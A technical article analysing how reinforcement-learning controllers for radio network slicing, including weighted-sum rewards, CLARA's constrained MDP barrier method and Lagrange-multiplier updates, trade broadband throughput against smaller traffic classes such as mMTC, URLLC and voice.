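Among the controllers with the original weights, the one with the highest broadband throughput, 4.168 Mb/s, sent the fewest mMTC packets, 16. The controller that sent the most mMTC packets, 37, had 13% lower broadband throughput, at 3.636 Mb/s. Ranking the two by total throughput alone would put the first controller ahead.

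Both controllers had the same weights, so the difference came from two seemingly technical choices, one of which was the discount factor. With every set of controls, mMTC did better at 0.99 than at 0.5, while broadband did better at 0.5 whenever the xApp could change the PRB shares. A possible reason is that an agent with the lower discount factor loses little by leaving a packet in the queue, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

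The other choice was what the xApp could control. An xApp that only picks scheduling rules cannot move PRBs between slices, and the better of the two scheduling-only xApps for broadband delivered about half of what broadband users requested. The four best controllers for broadband all set the PRB shares. At a discount factor of 0.5, however, controlling scheduling as well as the shares raised broadband throughput by just 1.3% and cut mMTC from 26 packets to 16. This change still increases the reward, because the extra 54 kb/s of broadband adds 3.9 points and the drop of ten mMTC packets subtracts 2.3.

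An engineer who reviewed only the weights would have missed all of this. The discount factor and the list of controls do not appear in an SLA, and nobody would normally ask a customer about them.

### When both classes gain

The team then raised the mMTC weight to 1.5, which they describe as a sixfold increase, though it is closer to 6.5 times. The median for the controller that had sent the fewest mMTC packets rose from 16 to 21. Broadband throughput also rose, by about 1%, to 4.208 Mb/s.

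This could not have happened in the two-class cell, where every PRB that went to telemetry lowered total throughput. On Colosseum, the broadband users wanted only 4 Mb/s each, and both controllers delivered about that much, so more PRBs would have helped them little. Training is also imperfect. The controller trained with the higher mMTC weight scores 308 at the original weights, while the one trained with those weights scores 304, so the first round of training apparently missed a better policy for its own objective. A 1% change in broadband could also be chance.

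Whatever its cause, the low mMTC figure was not necessary for fast broadband. An operator who sees a small class performing badly should not assume that the large class needs the capacity.

The higher weight still helped mMTC less than taking away control of scheduling, which gave 26 packets at the original weights. At a weight of 1.5, a packet counts as much as 21 kb/s of broadband, but moving from the 16-packet controller to the 37-packet one loses 25 kb/s of broadband per packet gained. The weight is therefore too low to make the 37-packet controller the better choice, just as a weight of 4 was below the threshold in the two-class cell. A more realistic cell has no single threshold, however, because the broadband lost per packet gained rises from about 5 kb/s between 16 and 26 packets to about 43 kb/s between 26 and 37.

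### What the packet counts can establish

Across these designs, gains for broadband tended to come with losses for mMTC. This is displacement, not starvation in the strict sense, because the mMTC users had no guaranteed minimum rate or maximum delay.

The xApps also could not take all of mMTC's PRBs. *PandORA* lists the 16 ways they were permitted to divide the 50 PRBs, and all of them gave mMTC at least 3. The list came from the training data and was not meant to guarantee mMTC a minimum, but it had that effect.

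Given that floor, a simple shortage of PRBs doesn't seem to explain the low packet counts. Broadband carried about 8.3 Mb/s for its two users on at most 36 PRBs, or at least 0.23 Mb/s per PRB. If the mMTC devices had similar signals, 3 PRBs could carry about 0.7 Mb/s, nearly eight times the traffic the two devices received. The median number of packets per measurement interval can also fall when the same packets go out in fewer, larger bursts. Measuring each packet's delay, or the share of packets delivered, would have shown whether the devices got worse service.

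The URLLC result is also weaker than it looks. A median buffer of zero means only that the buffer was empty in at least half of the measurements. It doesn't show what happened in the worst 1%, let alone to the one packet in 100,000 that matters for high-voltage electricity distribution. URLLC's weight in the reward was so small that the agents had almost no reason to protect it, so it probably did well mainly because it needed little capacity and always had at least 5 PRBs.

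### Faster control and a missing class

*PandORA* extended the comparison to 23 xApps, and several of its changes shifted the balance between classes without changing the weights. When the base station reported its measurements to the controller every 250 ms, instead of once a second as in the first experiments, the controller that had sent 16 mMTC packets sent 25, and broadband stayed at 4.14 Mb/s. The higher weight had achieved a smaller improvement. But faster control did not always help mMTC. With reports, measurements and actions all at 100 ms, the xApp that set only PRB shares at a discount factor of 0.5 raised broadband to 4.195 Mb/s, but its mMTC packets fell from 26 to 18.

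The learning method also mattered. The group tried deep Q-networks, which estimate the long-term value of each possible action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. With these networks, controlling the PRB shares gave the best result for both broadband and mMTC, so the conflict between the two seemed to ease, but broadband reached only 2.733 Mb/s at best. In another arrangement, one PPO agent set the shares and three more chose the scheduling rules, one for each slice. Replacing those three with deep Q-networks raised mMTC from 17 packets to 27 and lowered broadband by about 6%.

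The group also tested rewards based on the share of requested PRBs that a slice received. A slice that received its full request scored 1 whether it had requested 2 PRBs or 30, which put small and large classes on the same scale. The mMTC slice sent 22 packets under each of two such rewards, compared with 16 under the original reward, but broadband did somewhat worse. *PandORA* describes the original reward as performing well overall without penalising one slice over another, which is hard to reconcile with its mMTC count being the lowest of the three.

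Some tests used conditions that were absent from the agents' training. With moving users and light traffic, a single xApp and a pair of xApps gave the same medians for broadband and mMTC. With heavier traffic, the pair delivered about 16% more broadband and two more mMTC packets than the single xApp, whose median URLLC buffer rose to 52 bytes. Although 52 bytes is a small amount, the rise shows that the earlier zeros depended on the test conditions.

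Tsampazi's doctoral dissertation, *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), reprints these results and adds an analysis of conflicts between three of the 2023 xApps. The analysis compares the distribution of a quantity under two controllers. One measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance between the xApp that set only PRB shares and the one that also set scheduling, both at a discount factor of 0.5, was 0.14 for broadband throughput and 0.04 for the URLLC buffer. Tsampazi concludes that xApps with similar goals are prone to only minimal conflicts.

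The analysis covers broadband and URLLC but leaves out mMTC. In the 2023 experiment, the same two xApps differed by 1.3% on broadband and by 10 packets out of 26 on mMTC. The conflict scores may therefore be low more because the analysis omits mMTC than because the xApps agree. An operator who used such scores to decide which xApps to install would need a score for every class.

### Scoring each class against its own target

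Two controllers from Clemson University use a modified reward that does not put small classes at a disadvantage merely because they carry few bits. In *REAL* (2025), each slice scores 0 if it meets its target and loses points in proportion to its shortfall, down to −1. All three weights were 1, so a complete failure of mMTC lowers the reward as much as a complete failure of broadband. Exceeding the broadband target adds nothing to the reward.

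This removes much of the problem with the Colosseum reward, but the three scores are still added together, so an agent can raise its reward by letting one slice fail completely if that spares the other two a shortfall of more than 50% each. The lower limit of −1 creates another problem. URLLC's score reaches −1 when its average delay is twice the target, and further delay does not lower it. An agent that cannot get the delay back below that level cannot raise its reward by serving the slice.

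*REAL* could not test this reward under heavy load. It ran up to 12 users in software with an emulated radio channel, but the link between the programs overloaded when more than three users transmitted at once, so it activated them in rotating groups of three. Under these conditions, its PPO agent outperformed a deep Q-network and four fixed rules on all three slices.

Mostly the same researchers tested *DORA* in a simulator with deliberately excessive demand. *DORA* divides 106 PRBs among two URLLC users, two broadband users and ten mMTC devices, each of which needs 5 PRBs. The latency and throughput terms in its reward are printed with reversed signs, so the latency term penalises average delays below the 400 ms target and ignores longer ones. This is probably a misprint, because the corresponding formulas in *REAL* have the correct signs.

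With the signs corrected, serving one more mMTC device earns 0.01 points, which equals the penalty for letting average URLLC delay exceed its target by 8 ms. *DORA*'s results are consistent with this trade-off. A fixed split of 40% for URLLC, 40% for broadband and 20% for mMTC met the 400 ms target more often than the learned controller, which caught up at about 440 ms. *DORA* interprets this as a deliberate policy in which the agent occasionally allows minor violations of URLLC's SLA to improve overall performance.

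The fixed split left mMTC with 22 PRBs, enough for four of the ten devices, and served fewer mMTC devices than any other method.

### Separating thresholds from the objective

Yungaicela-Naula, Sharma and Scott-Hayward (2025), in *RSLAQ*, argue that earlier learned controllers failed to represent what operators actually promise. Their xApp sorts an operator's requirements into three groups:

- **outage thresholds**, which a slice must not cross, such as a minimum broadband throughput or a maximum URLLC buffer;
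- **soft targets**, which save resources but are not part of the promise, such as an upper limit on broadband throughput;
- **quantities to optimise** once the slices meet the first two.

If any slice crosses an outage threshold, the agent gets a negative score and the training episode ends, so it also loses any later rewards. Missing a soft target ends the episode with a score of 0. Otherwise, the agent earns a positive weighted sum of throughput and the other quantities. Extra broadband throughput therefore cannot make up for a URLLC outage in the same step, though it could in an ordinary weighted sum.

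The printed formula is unclear about how to score the agent when broadband exceeds its upper limit while URLLC is in outage. Both rules apply, and the one that gives a score of 0 comes first. If the first rule takes precedence, the agent gets 0 instead of a negative score when broadband may be taking URLLC's capacity.

*RSLAQ* also reserves half the PRBs as fixed shares for slices with guarantees and lets the agent divide only the other half, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the reward.

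*RSLAQ* tested its xApp in a detailed simulation with 50 PRBs and 20 users, against a controller that follows the approach of Tsampazi and colleagues and maximises a weighted sum. Under normal traffic, the weighted-sum controller carried far more machine-type (MTC) traffic than the xApp did, but it broke URLLC's outage threshold. On Colosseum, the small MTC class had done badly instead, which suggests that the class a weighted sum harms depends on the traffic, the weights and the training.

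In three of the scenarios, *RSLAQ* kept broadband and URLLC within their thresholds more than 95% of the time. With heavy traffic and twice the guaranteed broadband rate, the share fell to about 80%. Both figures are far below the 99.999% that the paper's example policy requires for URLLC. Separating the thresholds made the reward describe the SLA more accurately, but the thresholds still act as penalties during training. Other experiments have found that a penalty in the reward is not enough to keep a guarantee.

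In the last scenario, URLLC needed more capacity than all 50 of the cell's PRBs could provide. The reward stayed negative throughout training, and the researchers concluded that no acceptable policy existed. In this situation, the system is designed to alert the operator, who can correct the guarantees or add capacity, and to return to an earlier configuration in the meantime. A weighted sum gives no such warning, because it has a best available score whether or not the guarantees can be met.

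MTC had no guarantee in any scenario, so the very little it received in the scenario with the doubled broadband rate is again displacement rather than starvation.

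## Constraints on long-run averages: the CLARA slicing controller

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the guarantees separate from the reward. The agent still maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but each class has its own cost and a limit on it. *CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) used a CMDP to divide a base station's bandwidth among three slices. The controller, also named CLARA, ran only in a numerical simulation, and its learning method is no longer new. But the paper gives detailed traffic and bandwidth figures, so readers can check how each class fared.

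### The definition and its use in slicing

In each time slot the agent receives a reward *r*, and each class incurs a cost *c*. The task is to find the policy that maximises

E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

subject to, for every class,

E[*c*₀ + γ*c*₁ + γ²*c*₂ + …] ≤ ω.

Here E is the average over random traffic and any random choices the policy makes, and ω is the limit for that class. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses the same definition, so the definition is still current.

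CLARA makes one decision per second. The state is the number of active users in each slice, and the action is the bandwidth for each slice. If a slice receives bandwidth *b* and its users want *d*, it carries the smaller of the two, and the reward is the total carried by all three slices. The cost for each slice is the unmet share of its demand:

*c* = 1 − min(*b*, *d*) / *d*.

A slice that gets half of its demand has a cost of 0.5, whether that demand is 200 kb/s or 200 Mb/s. No amount of extra throughput can make up for exceeding a limit.

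These cumulative limits apply to a long-run total, so good seconds can offset bad ones. CLARA also has instantaneous constraints, which must hold in every slot. The three bandwidths together must not exceed the cell's capacity, and each slice's average latency must stay below a maximum. The controller can check the bandwidth limit by addition, but it cannot calculate latency in advance, so a second neural network learns to predict it. If the predicted latency of a proposed allocation is too high, CLARA replaces the allocation with the nearest acceptable one.

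### Three measures of class size

The simulated base station serves video, voice (telephone calls over 4G) and URLLC. Its capacity is 100 Mb/s, or 102,400 kb/s in the paper's binary units. The table gives each slice's average traffic, with its share of the total in brackets.

| Measure | Video | Voice | URLLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50.2 (49%) | 49.4 (49%) | 1.9 (2%) |
| Packets per second | 5,951 (91%) | 602 (9%) | 10.7 (0.2%) |
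| Demand in kb/s | 7,002 (2.3%) | 188 (0.06%) | 295,290 (97.6%) |

URLLC has a tiny share of the users and packets but the vast majority of the bits, while voice has almost half the users and hardly any of the bits. The label "URLLC" doesn't describe this slice well, because it sends large files, not the 255-byte bursts that protect an electricity grid. Its demand is also higher than the paper's traffic model implies. At the stated mean of 2 MB, 10.7 files a second would be about 170 Mb/s. Both the slice's demand and this lower estimate exceed the cell's capacity.

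Liu and colleagues compared CLARA with four fixed rules and several learned controllers, including unconstrained PPO. The next table shows each average allocation divided by the slice's average demand, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

| Allocation | Video | Voice | URLLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 4.9 | 182 | 0.12 |
| By number of users | 7.2 | 265 | 0.007 |
| By number of packets | 13 | 50 | 0.0006 |
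| By demand | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 3.2 | 64 | 0.23 |
| CLARA | 3.9 | 39 | 0.23 |

Allocation by users gives URLLC less than 1% of its demand and leaves about nine-tenths of the cell idle, because video and voice cannot use what they receive. Allocation by packets is even worse for URLLC.

Allocation by demand uses the cell's full capacity and gives each class the same fraction of its demand, but that fraction is about a third. This is unreasonable for voice, because the missing two-thirds of its demand is only 124 kb/s, about 0.1% of the cell's capacity. If voice were guaranteed full service, this shortfall would be starvation in the strict sense.

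CLARA allocates bandwidth directly in bits per second, so a unit of bandwidth carries as much for one class as for another. In the two-class cell, by contrast, broadband carried more bits per PRB than telemetry, so the reward favored starving telemetry. At CLARA's average demands, URLLC can use any capacity that voice does not get, and total throughput is 102,400 kb/s whether voice receives full service or none. Total throughput therefore does not show whether voice is starved, and the reward gives the agent no reason to either serve voice or cut it off. A limit on voice's cost gives the agent a reason to serve it, and at these demands the limit does not reduce total throughput.

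### How the barrier keeps a policy inside its limits

CLARA learns with a version of interior-point policy optimisation, a method introduced in *IPO* (2019). It adds a term to the objective for each cumulative limit:

(1/*t*) × log(ω − *J*),

where *J* is the policy's long-run cost for that class and *t* is a positive setting. While the cost is well below its limit, this term changes slowly. As the cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and outweighs any gain in throughput. A larger *t* makes the barrier thinner, so the policy can move closer to the limit before the term has much effect.

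The logarithm has no value once the cost exceeds the limit, so training must first find a feasible policy. CLARA does this in two phases:

1. It starts from a random policy and ignores throughput. It reduces the first class's cost until it meets the limit, puts a barrier on that cost, then does the same for the second class, and so on.
2. It maximises throughput with all the barriers in place. Each time the policy settles, CLARA multiplies *t* by a fixed factor greater than 1.

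The original method kept *t* constant. Liu and colleagues raise it gradually because a large *t* makes training fluctuate near the limit.

The two-class cell shows what the barrier does. Suppose telemetry always has data waiting and has a guaranteed rate of 1 Mb/s. With *n* PRBs for telemetry, the controller maximises

50 − 0.4*n* + (1/*t*) × log(0.1*n* − 1).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *n* = 10 + 2.5/*t*. With *t* = 1, telemetry gets 12.5 PRBs and total throughput is 45 Mb/s, 1 Mb/s below the best possible. With *t* = 10, telemetry gets 10.25 PRBs and the shortfall is 0.1 Mb/s. When the signal halves, the same calculation gives 20 + 2.2/*t* PRBs, and the shortfall is again 1/*t* Mb/s without any retuning.

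The loss in this example equals the general bound. With *m* limits, the best policy under the barriers falls short of the best feasible policy by at most *m*/*t*. For three limits and *t* = 100, the gap would be at most 0.03 in the units of the objective.

The bound assumes that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. This fails if the telemetry devices send exactly 1 Mb/s, because no allocation can deliver more than that, and the barrier then has no finite value anywhere. The standard proof also assumes that the problem has a single peak, so that a policy which no small change can improve is the best one. This is generally not true when the policy is a neural network.

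The bound also applies to an approximate objective that the agent optimises at each update, not directly to long-run throughput. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a single update can lose, but for a different objective from the one in their program, which uses the simpler PPO objective for speed. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists no theoretical guarantee that the original method is safe or finds a near-optimal policy. Belouadah and colleagues criticise penalty methods, which include this one, for producing either overly cautious policies or persistent violations unless they are carefully tuned. The main alternative adjusts the weight on each constraint during training.

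### Better average bandwidth, worse service

In the simulation, unconstrained PPO earned slightly more reward than CLARA but broke the limits by a wide margin. The original barrier method, which uses a fixed *t*, also broke them. CLARA kept its cumulative costs within the limits and still achieved a fairly high reward. Most of its training runs settled within 100 rounds of updates.

The experiments set a limit for one slice at a time, or for video and voice together. None set limits for all three slices at once, as an operator with three SLAs would need to.

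PPO's average allocation is more than three times average demand for video and 64 times for voice, so the averages show no sign that either class might be underserved. CLARA allocates less to voice on average, about 7,400 kb/s against PPO's 12,000. An engineer who compared these averages would conclude that PPO serves voice better.

The breach is visible only in the cost of each slot, because a class cannot carry unused bandwidth over from one second to the next. If voice received 24,000 kb/s every other second and nothing in between, its average allocation would match PPO's, but its average cost would be 0.5. To check whether a guarantee holds, operators therefore need the unmet share of demand in each slot, not just the average share of PRBs.

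CLARA's own averages also look wasteful. Video and voice together receive about 27,000 kb/s more than their average demand, over a quarter of the cell's capacity, while URLLC gets less than it needs. Some reserve makes sense because the controller sets each second's bandwidths before that second's traffic arrives, but this can hardly explain giving voice 39 times what it needs.

### What a discounted average permits

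Suppose the operator limits voice's average cost to 1% and sets the discount factor γ to 0.99. The discount weights add up to 100, so ω is 1. A policy could serve voice perfectly for 459 seconds and then stop serving it permanently. The outage's discounted cost would be 100 × 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.99, which is below ω. With γ = 0.999, the outage could begin after 77 minutes.

CLARA's state contains only user counts, so its policy cannot count seconds in this way, but it can ration service by load. A policy that cuts voice off completely in the busiest 1% of slots, about 14 minutes a day, also has an average cost of about 1%. An agent is most likely to gain from using voice's capacity for something else in those slots. Losing 1% of voice traffic evenly throughout the day would have the same average cost, but callers would barely notice.

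An expectation also averages over separate runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One earns a point and causes one unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. If damage may never exceed five units, the best policy takes the harmful action five times and stops. If only the *expected* damage must be at most five, the best policy that ignores the past takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 each time. Damage then averages exactly five units, but about a third of episodes exceed five and one in six causes none.

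Network contracts have traditionally promised something closer to the stricter version. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes guaranteed service as a contract under which bounds on delay, loss or throughput hold for the whole of a session, as long as the sender keeps to its agreed traffic. Excellent service in one customer's session does not help another customer whose session failed.

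*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that limiting expected cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of failure, although a suitable choice of cost can make the first imply the second. For example, an inequality in the survey by Wachi and colleagues shows that the probability of any failure in a session is at most the expected number of failed slots. To keep 99% of sessions free of failure, an operator could therefore limit the expected number of failed slots to 0.01 per session.

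This can be much too cautious when failures cluster. If 1% of sessions fail and each of them fails for ten slots, the expected number of failed slots per session is 0.1, ten times the limit, even though the policy meets the guarantee. According to Wachi and colleagues, constraints that must hold with certainty usually provide more safety but less reward. A limit on the average may be better for a class that can tolerate some lost packets.

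### Why the best policy may be random

Suppose the operator of the two-class cell allows telemetry to go without service in 10% of slots, and the controller can give telemetry either nothing, for a total of 50 Mb/s, or 10 PRBs, for a total of 46 Mb/s. If every slot looks the same and the controller always makes the same choice, it must give telemetry 10 PRBs to stay within the limit. The optimal policy deliberately gives telemetry nothing in a random 10% of slots, which exactly meets the limit and raises the average total to 46.4 Mb/s.

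No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty of 4 Mb/s for each slot without service, both options and every mixture of them score 46. With any other penalty, one of the two options scores higher than the other and than any mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that a single weighted reward always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in some constrained problems every deterministic policy is worse than a randomized one.

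The amount of randomness is usually small. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that with *M* constraints, if any policy is feasible, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a policy without randomness. For CLARA's three slices, this would mean up to three extra allocations. But *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random decisions are hard to defend to customers because they raise questions of accountability and explanation. Considering only policies without randomness can reduce reward, and even deciding whether such a policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

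The best policy also depends on how often runs begin in each state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which the agent begins in one of two states, and in one of them the rewarding move counts against a constraint. If 80% of runs begin there, the best policy makes the move only a quarter of the time. If only half begin there, it can always make the move, because the other half provide enough slack. Similarly, a slicing controller trained mainly on quiet cells could meet its limits on average while serving a class badly after every busy start.

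A related problem occurs in processes that can settle permanently into separate groups of states. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. Under that principle, the rest of an optimal policy is still optimal from any state it reaches. Limiting the frequencies in each individual run avoids this violation.

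### When demand exceeds capacity

If the guarantees together need more capacity than the cell has, the CMDP has no feasible policy, but the controller must still choose an action.

If no policy can meet all the limits, CLARA's first phase, as printed, would never end. It would keep trying to reduce the cost of whichever class it could not satisfy, while the barriers protected the classes it had already dealt with. The order in which an engineer happened to list the classes would then act as a priority ranking, and the shortage would fall on a class near the end. With a small model whose probabilities are known, engineers could use linear programming to check beforehand whether any policy meets all the limits. Liu and colleagues designed CLARA for networks where traffic and user behaviour are unknown, so an exact check is impossible.

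One of the CLARA simulations included a shortage, in which URLLC demand exceeded the capacity of the entire cell. Each second, a simulated user leaves with a probability equal to the unmet share of the slice's demand, and poor service also gradually reduces new arrivals. Allocation by demand left all three classes dissatisfied and lost all the users. CLARA gave more to video and voice, whose users it could satisfy, and kept more people on the network. That may well be the best use of the cell, but it also determines which customers are lost, and CLARA learned this allocation in training without any ranking from the operator.

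Departures also weaken the constraint. The number of URLLC users started at an average of 10 but is 1.9 in the traffic table, probably because most of them left. Video and voice stayed close to their initial 50. URLLC may therefore have few users partly because it got poor service. When a class has no users, its demand is zero and the cost formula divides zero by zero. If the program assigns such a slot zero cost, which seems natural, a controller can bring a class within its limit by driving its users away. An operator could prevent this by counting users who left because of poor service as unserved.

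## Multipliers that rise while a guarantee is broken

CLARA uses a barrier to keep its policy within the limits. The main alternative adds a penalty for breaking each guarantee and lets the controller adjust the penalty's weight. This weight, the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the guarantee is broken and falls while there is slack, so nobody has to guess the right value beforehand. Lu and colleagues call constrained reinforcement learning the predominant approach to safe learning in radio networks, and multipliers are among its most common tools.

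### The Lagrangian and its update

In a CMDP, the policy maximises a long-run reward *J*ᵣ while each class's long-run cost *J*ₖ stays at or below a limit ωₖ. The Lagrangian combines all of this in one expression:

*L* = *J*ᵣ − λ₁(*J*₁ − ω₁) − λ₂(*J*₂ − ω₂) − …

Each multiplier λₖ is zero or positive. While the multipliers are fixed, standard reinforcement learning can maximise *L*. Let *D*(λ) be the highest value of *L* over all policies. If a policy meets every limit, none of its brackets is positive, so its value of *L* is at least its reward. *D*(λ) is therefore at least the best reward available within the limits, and the multipliers that minimise *D* give the tightest such bound. NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro (2022), in *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks*, note that under mild conditions this bound is exact for guarantees on long-run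 averages, and that it stays close when a sufficiently flexible neural network represents the policy.

The slope of *D* with respect to λₖ is ωₖ − *J*ₖ, measured under the best policy for the current multipliers. Moving downhill therefore means

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η × (*J*ₖ − ωₖ)),

where η is the step size. For a minimum rate, the bracket is the shortfall, which is the guaranteed rate minus the actual rate. The multiplier cannot go below zero, since a negative price would reward the controller for breaking the guarantee.

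A learned controller cannot find a new best policy after every multiplier update, so it usually improves the policy a little, updates the multipliers and repeats. Lu and colleagues explain that PPO-Lagrangian, which adds multipliers to PPO, also trains a separate critic for each cost.

### Eight intervals without service

In the two-class cell, suppose telemetry now offers 2 Mb/s, twice its guaranteed 1 Mb/s. In each interval, the controller chooses the number of PRBs *n* for telemetry, from 0 to 20, to maximise

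50 − 0.4*n* − λ(1 − 0.1*n*).

Telemetry gets nothing while λ is below 4 and all 20 PRBs once λ is above 4, the same threshold as for the fixed penalty on telemetry's shortfall. The table starts at λ = 0.25 and uses a step size of 0.5.

| Interval | Multiplier | Telemetry (Mb/s) | Broadband (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 to 7 | 1.25 to 3.25 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0 | 50 |
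| 9 | 4.25 | 2 | 40 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 0 | 50 |
| 11 | 4.25 | 2 | 40 |

Telemetry gets no service for the first eight intervals. From the ninth on, it alternates between 2 Mb/s and nothing, which averages 1 Mb/s, so the guarantee holds only on average.

The alternation doesn't increase total throughput, which switches between 42 and 50 Mb/s and averages 46 Mb/s, the same as a steady 10 PRBs for telemetry would give. The controller never settles on 10 PRBs because its objective is linear in *n*, so it is highest at one end of the range unless λ = 4, where all allocations score the same. The multiplier keeps jumping over that value.

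Whether telemetry starves depends on the interval length. With one-second intervals, the later pattern satisfies a rate guarantee averaged over two seconds, 3GPP's default window. With ten-second intervals, telemetry gets no service for entire windows. In both cases, a 50 ms delay guarantee would fail, and so would the rate guarantee during the first eight intervals.

The long-run average holds because the accumulated shortfall stops growing. Each update adds η times the shortfall to the multiplier, so unless the multiplier hits zero, the accumulated shortfall equals the multiplier's total rise divided by η. Here the multiplier rises by 4, which corresponds to eight intervals of guaranteed traffic. Telemetry never gets this traffic back, but the loss affects the average less over time. Telemetry's average rate is 0.92 Mb/s after 100 intervals and 0.99 Mb/s after 800. More generally, if a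 multiplier stays bounded, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

A smaller step size makes the wait longer. With a step size of 0.1, telemetry would go without service for 38 intervals.

Designers can prevent the alternation by counting only shortfalls, as the fixed penalty did. The multiplier then stops at 4.25, and telemetry gets exactly 1 Mb/s in every interval from the ninth on. However, because a shortfall is never negative, the multiplier can never fall, so a single period of shortfall raises it permanently.

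### When no allocation can meet the guarantee

If telemetry's signal weakens until each PRB carries only 0.008 Mb/s, all 100 PRBs together carry 0.8 Mb/s, so the guarantee is infeasible. Each PRB given to telemetry now lowers total throughput by 0.492 Mb/s and reduces the shortfall by 0.008 Mb/s, which raises the threshold to 0.492 / 0.008 = 61.5.

If the multiplier starts at 0.25 again, it takes 123 intervals to pass 61.5, and telemetry gets nothing until then. The controller then gives telemetry the whole cell, which leaves broadband with nothing. Telemetry is still 0.2 Mb/s short, so the multiplier keeps rising, now by 0.1 per interval, and broadband never recovers. An unbounded multiplier that keeps rising eventually passes any threshold, whereas a fixed penalty might be below it.

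Broadband has no guarantee, so this is not starvation in the strict sense. It would be starvation if it happened to a third class whose SLA nobody had entered into the controller as a constraint.

The effects also outlast the bad signal. After 1,000 such intervals the multiplier is about 149. If the signal then returns to 0.1 Mb/s per PRB, the multiplier takes another 291 intervals to fall below 4. Until then, telemetry gets twice its guaranteed rate and broadband gets 40 Mb/s. Control engineers call this kind of build-up "windup".

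**Admission control** reduces the promised traffic until it fits. Suppose the guarantee covers ten devices at 0.1 Mb/s each. With the weak signal, each device needs 12.5 PRBs, so the operator could keep four devices, using 50 PRBs, and leave half the cell to broadband. *Common Radio Resource Management Policy for Multimedia Traffic* (2026) reduces the number of users requesting resources when they cannot all be served. Where possible, real-time video users who had resources in the previous round keep enough for minimum quality.

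A controller can also abandon a whole slice. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), it may cut a guaranteed slice to its minimum share and give the rest to best-effort traffic. The score rewards such cuts because it gives credit only for meeting the SLA in full, so delivering 0.8 Mb/s for telemetry scores no higher than delivering none. According to the paper, an SLA that gave credit for partial delivery would change the preferred allocation.

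**A bounded multiplier** limits how much the controller will sacrifice for a guarantee. *LOLLA* (2026), a learned controller that adapts radio transmissions to signal conditions, keeps the multiplier on its error rate between zero and a fixed maximum. In the two-class cell, if the guarantee takes *N* PRBs, the threshold is 0.5*N* − 1. With a maximum just above 49, the controller would protect telemetry whenever 100 PRBs are enough and abandon the guarantee only when they are not. With a maximum of 20, it would abandon the guarantee as soon as telemetry needed more than 42 PRBs, even if the cell could still meet it. Real networks rarely have such a simple formula, so choosing the maximum takes some of the guesswork that multipliers were supposed to remove.

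**Relaxable constraints** let the controller lower a guarantee in exchange for a penalty. *Min Flow Rate Maximization for Software Defined Radio Access Networks* (2013) subtracts a violation variable from each guaranteed rate so that the problem always has a solution. *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to learned controllers, with a penalty that grows with the relaxation.

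Suppose the two-class controller incurs a penalty of 50*z*² for lowering telemetry's guarantee by *z* Mb/s. With the weak signal, the best *z* is 0.615, which gives telemetry about 0.385 Mb/s from 48 PRBs and leaves broadband about 26 Mb/s. This is the only one of these remedies that shares the shortage gradually. But with the normal signal, the same penalty gives telemetry 0.96 Mb/s, a small and unnecessary breach. Adding 5*z* to the penalty would prevent this, because the penalty for relaxing the guarantee would then exceed the throughput gained.

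### Feeding the multipliers to the policy

Training normally ends with one fixed policy. In the two-class cell, a policy frozen when the multiplier is 3.75 never serves telemetry, and one frozen at 4.25 always gives it 2 Mb/s. Neither policy reproduces the alternation between these two allocations that met the guarantee on average.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solved this problem with state augmentation, which adds the current multipliers to what the policy observes. During training, the designers draw many sets of multipliers and teach the policy to maximise the Lagrangian for each. After training, the neural network stays fixed, but the controller keeps updating the multipliers from measured service, so the policy can still react to a broken guarantee. In the two-class cell, the policy would learn to give telemetry 20 PRBs whenever the multiplier exceeds the threshold for the current signal.

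NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues adapted the method to radio networks and proved that it works under these assumptions:

- the value of each constraint always stays between −*G* and *G*;
- some policy meets every constraint with room to spare;
- small changes in the controller's decisions cause only small changes in performance, at a rate of at most *M*;
- the network can approximate the best decisions across the multipliers to within an average error of ε.

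As the running time goes to infinity, the average service then meets every constraint with probability one. The expected utility falls short of the optimum by at most

*c*η*G*²/2 + *M*ε,

where *c* is the number of constraints. In the two-class simulation, *c* and *G* are 1 and η is 0.5, so the first term allows a loss of 0.25 Mb/s. The actual long-run loss is zero.

The theorem covers each individual run, whereas an ordinary CMDP lets good service in one run make up for bad service in another. But within a run, good intervals can still make up for bad ones, and the theorem sets no deadline for meeting the guarantee. The theorem also requires that the guarantee can be met with room to spare, so it does not apply to infeasible guarantees, whose multipliers can rise forever.

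### Better service for the worst-served users

NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues tested the method in simulations where transmitter-receiver pairs interfered with one another. The controller set each transmitter's power to maximise the total data rate, with a required minimum average of 0.6 bits per second per hertz for every receiver, or 6 Mb/s on the simulated 10 MHz band.

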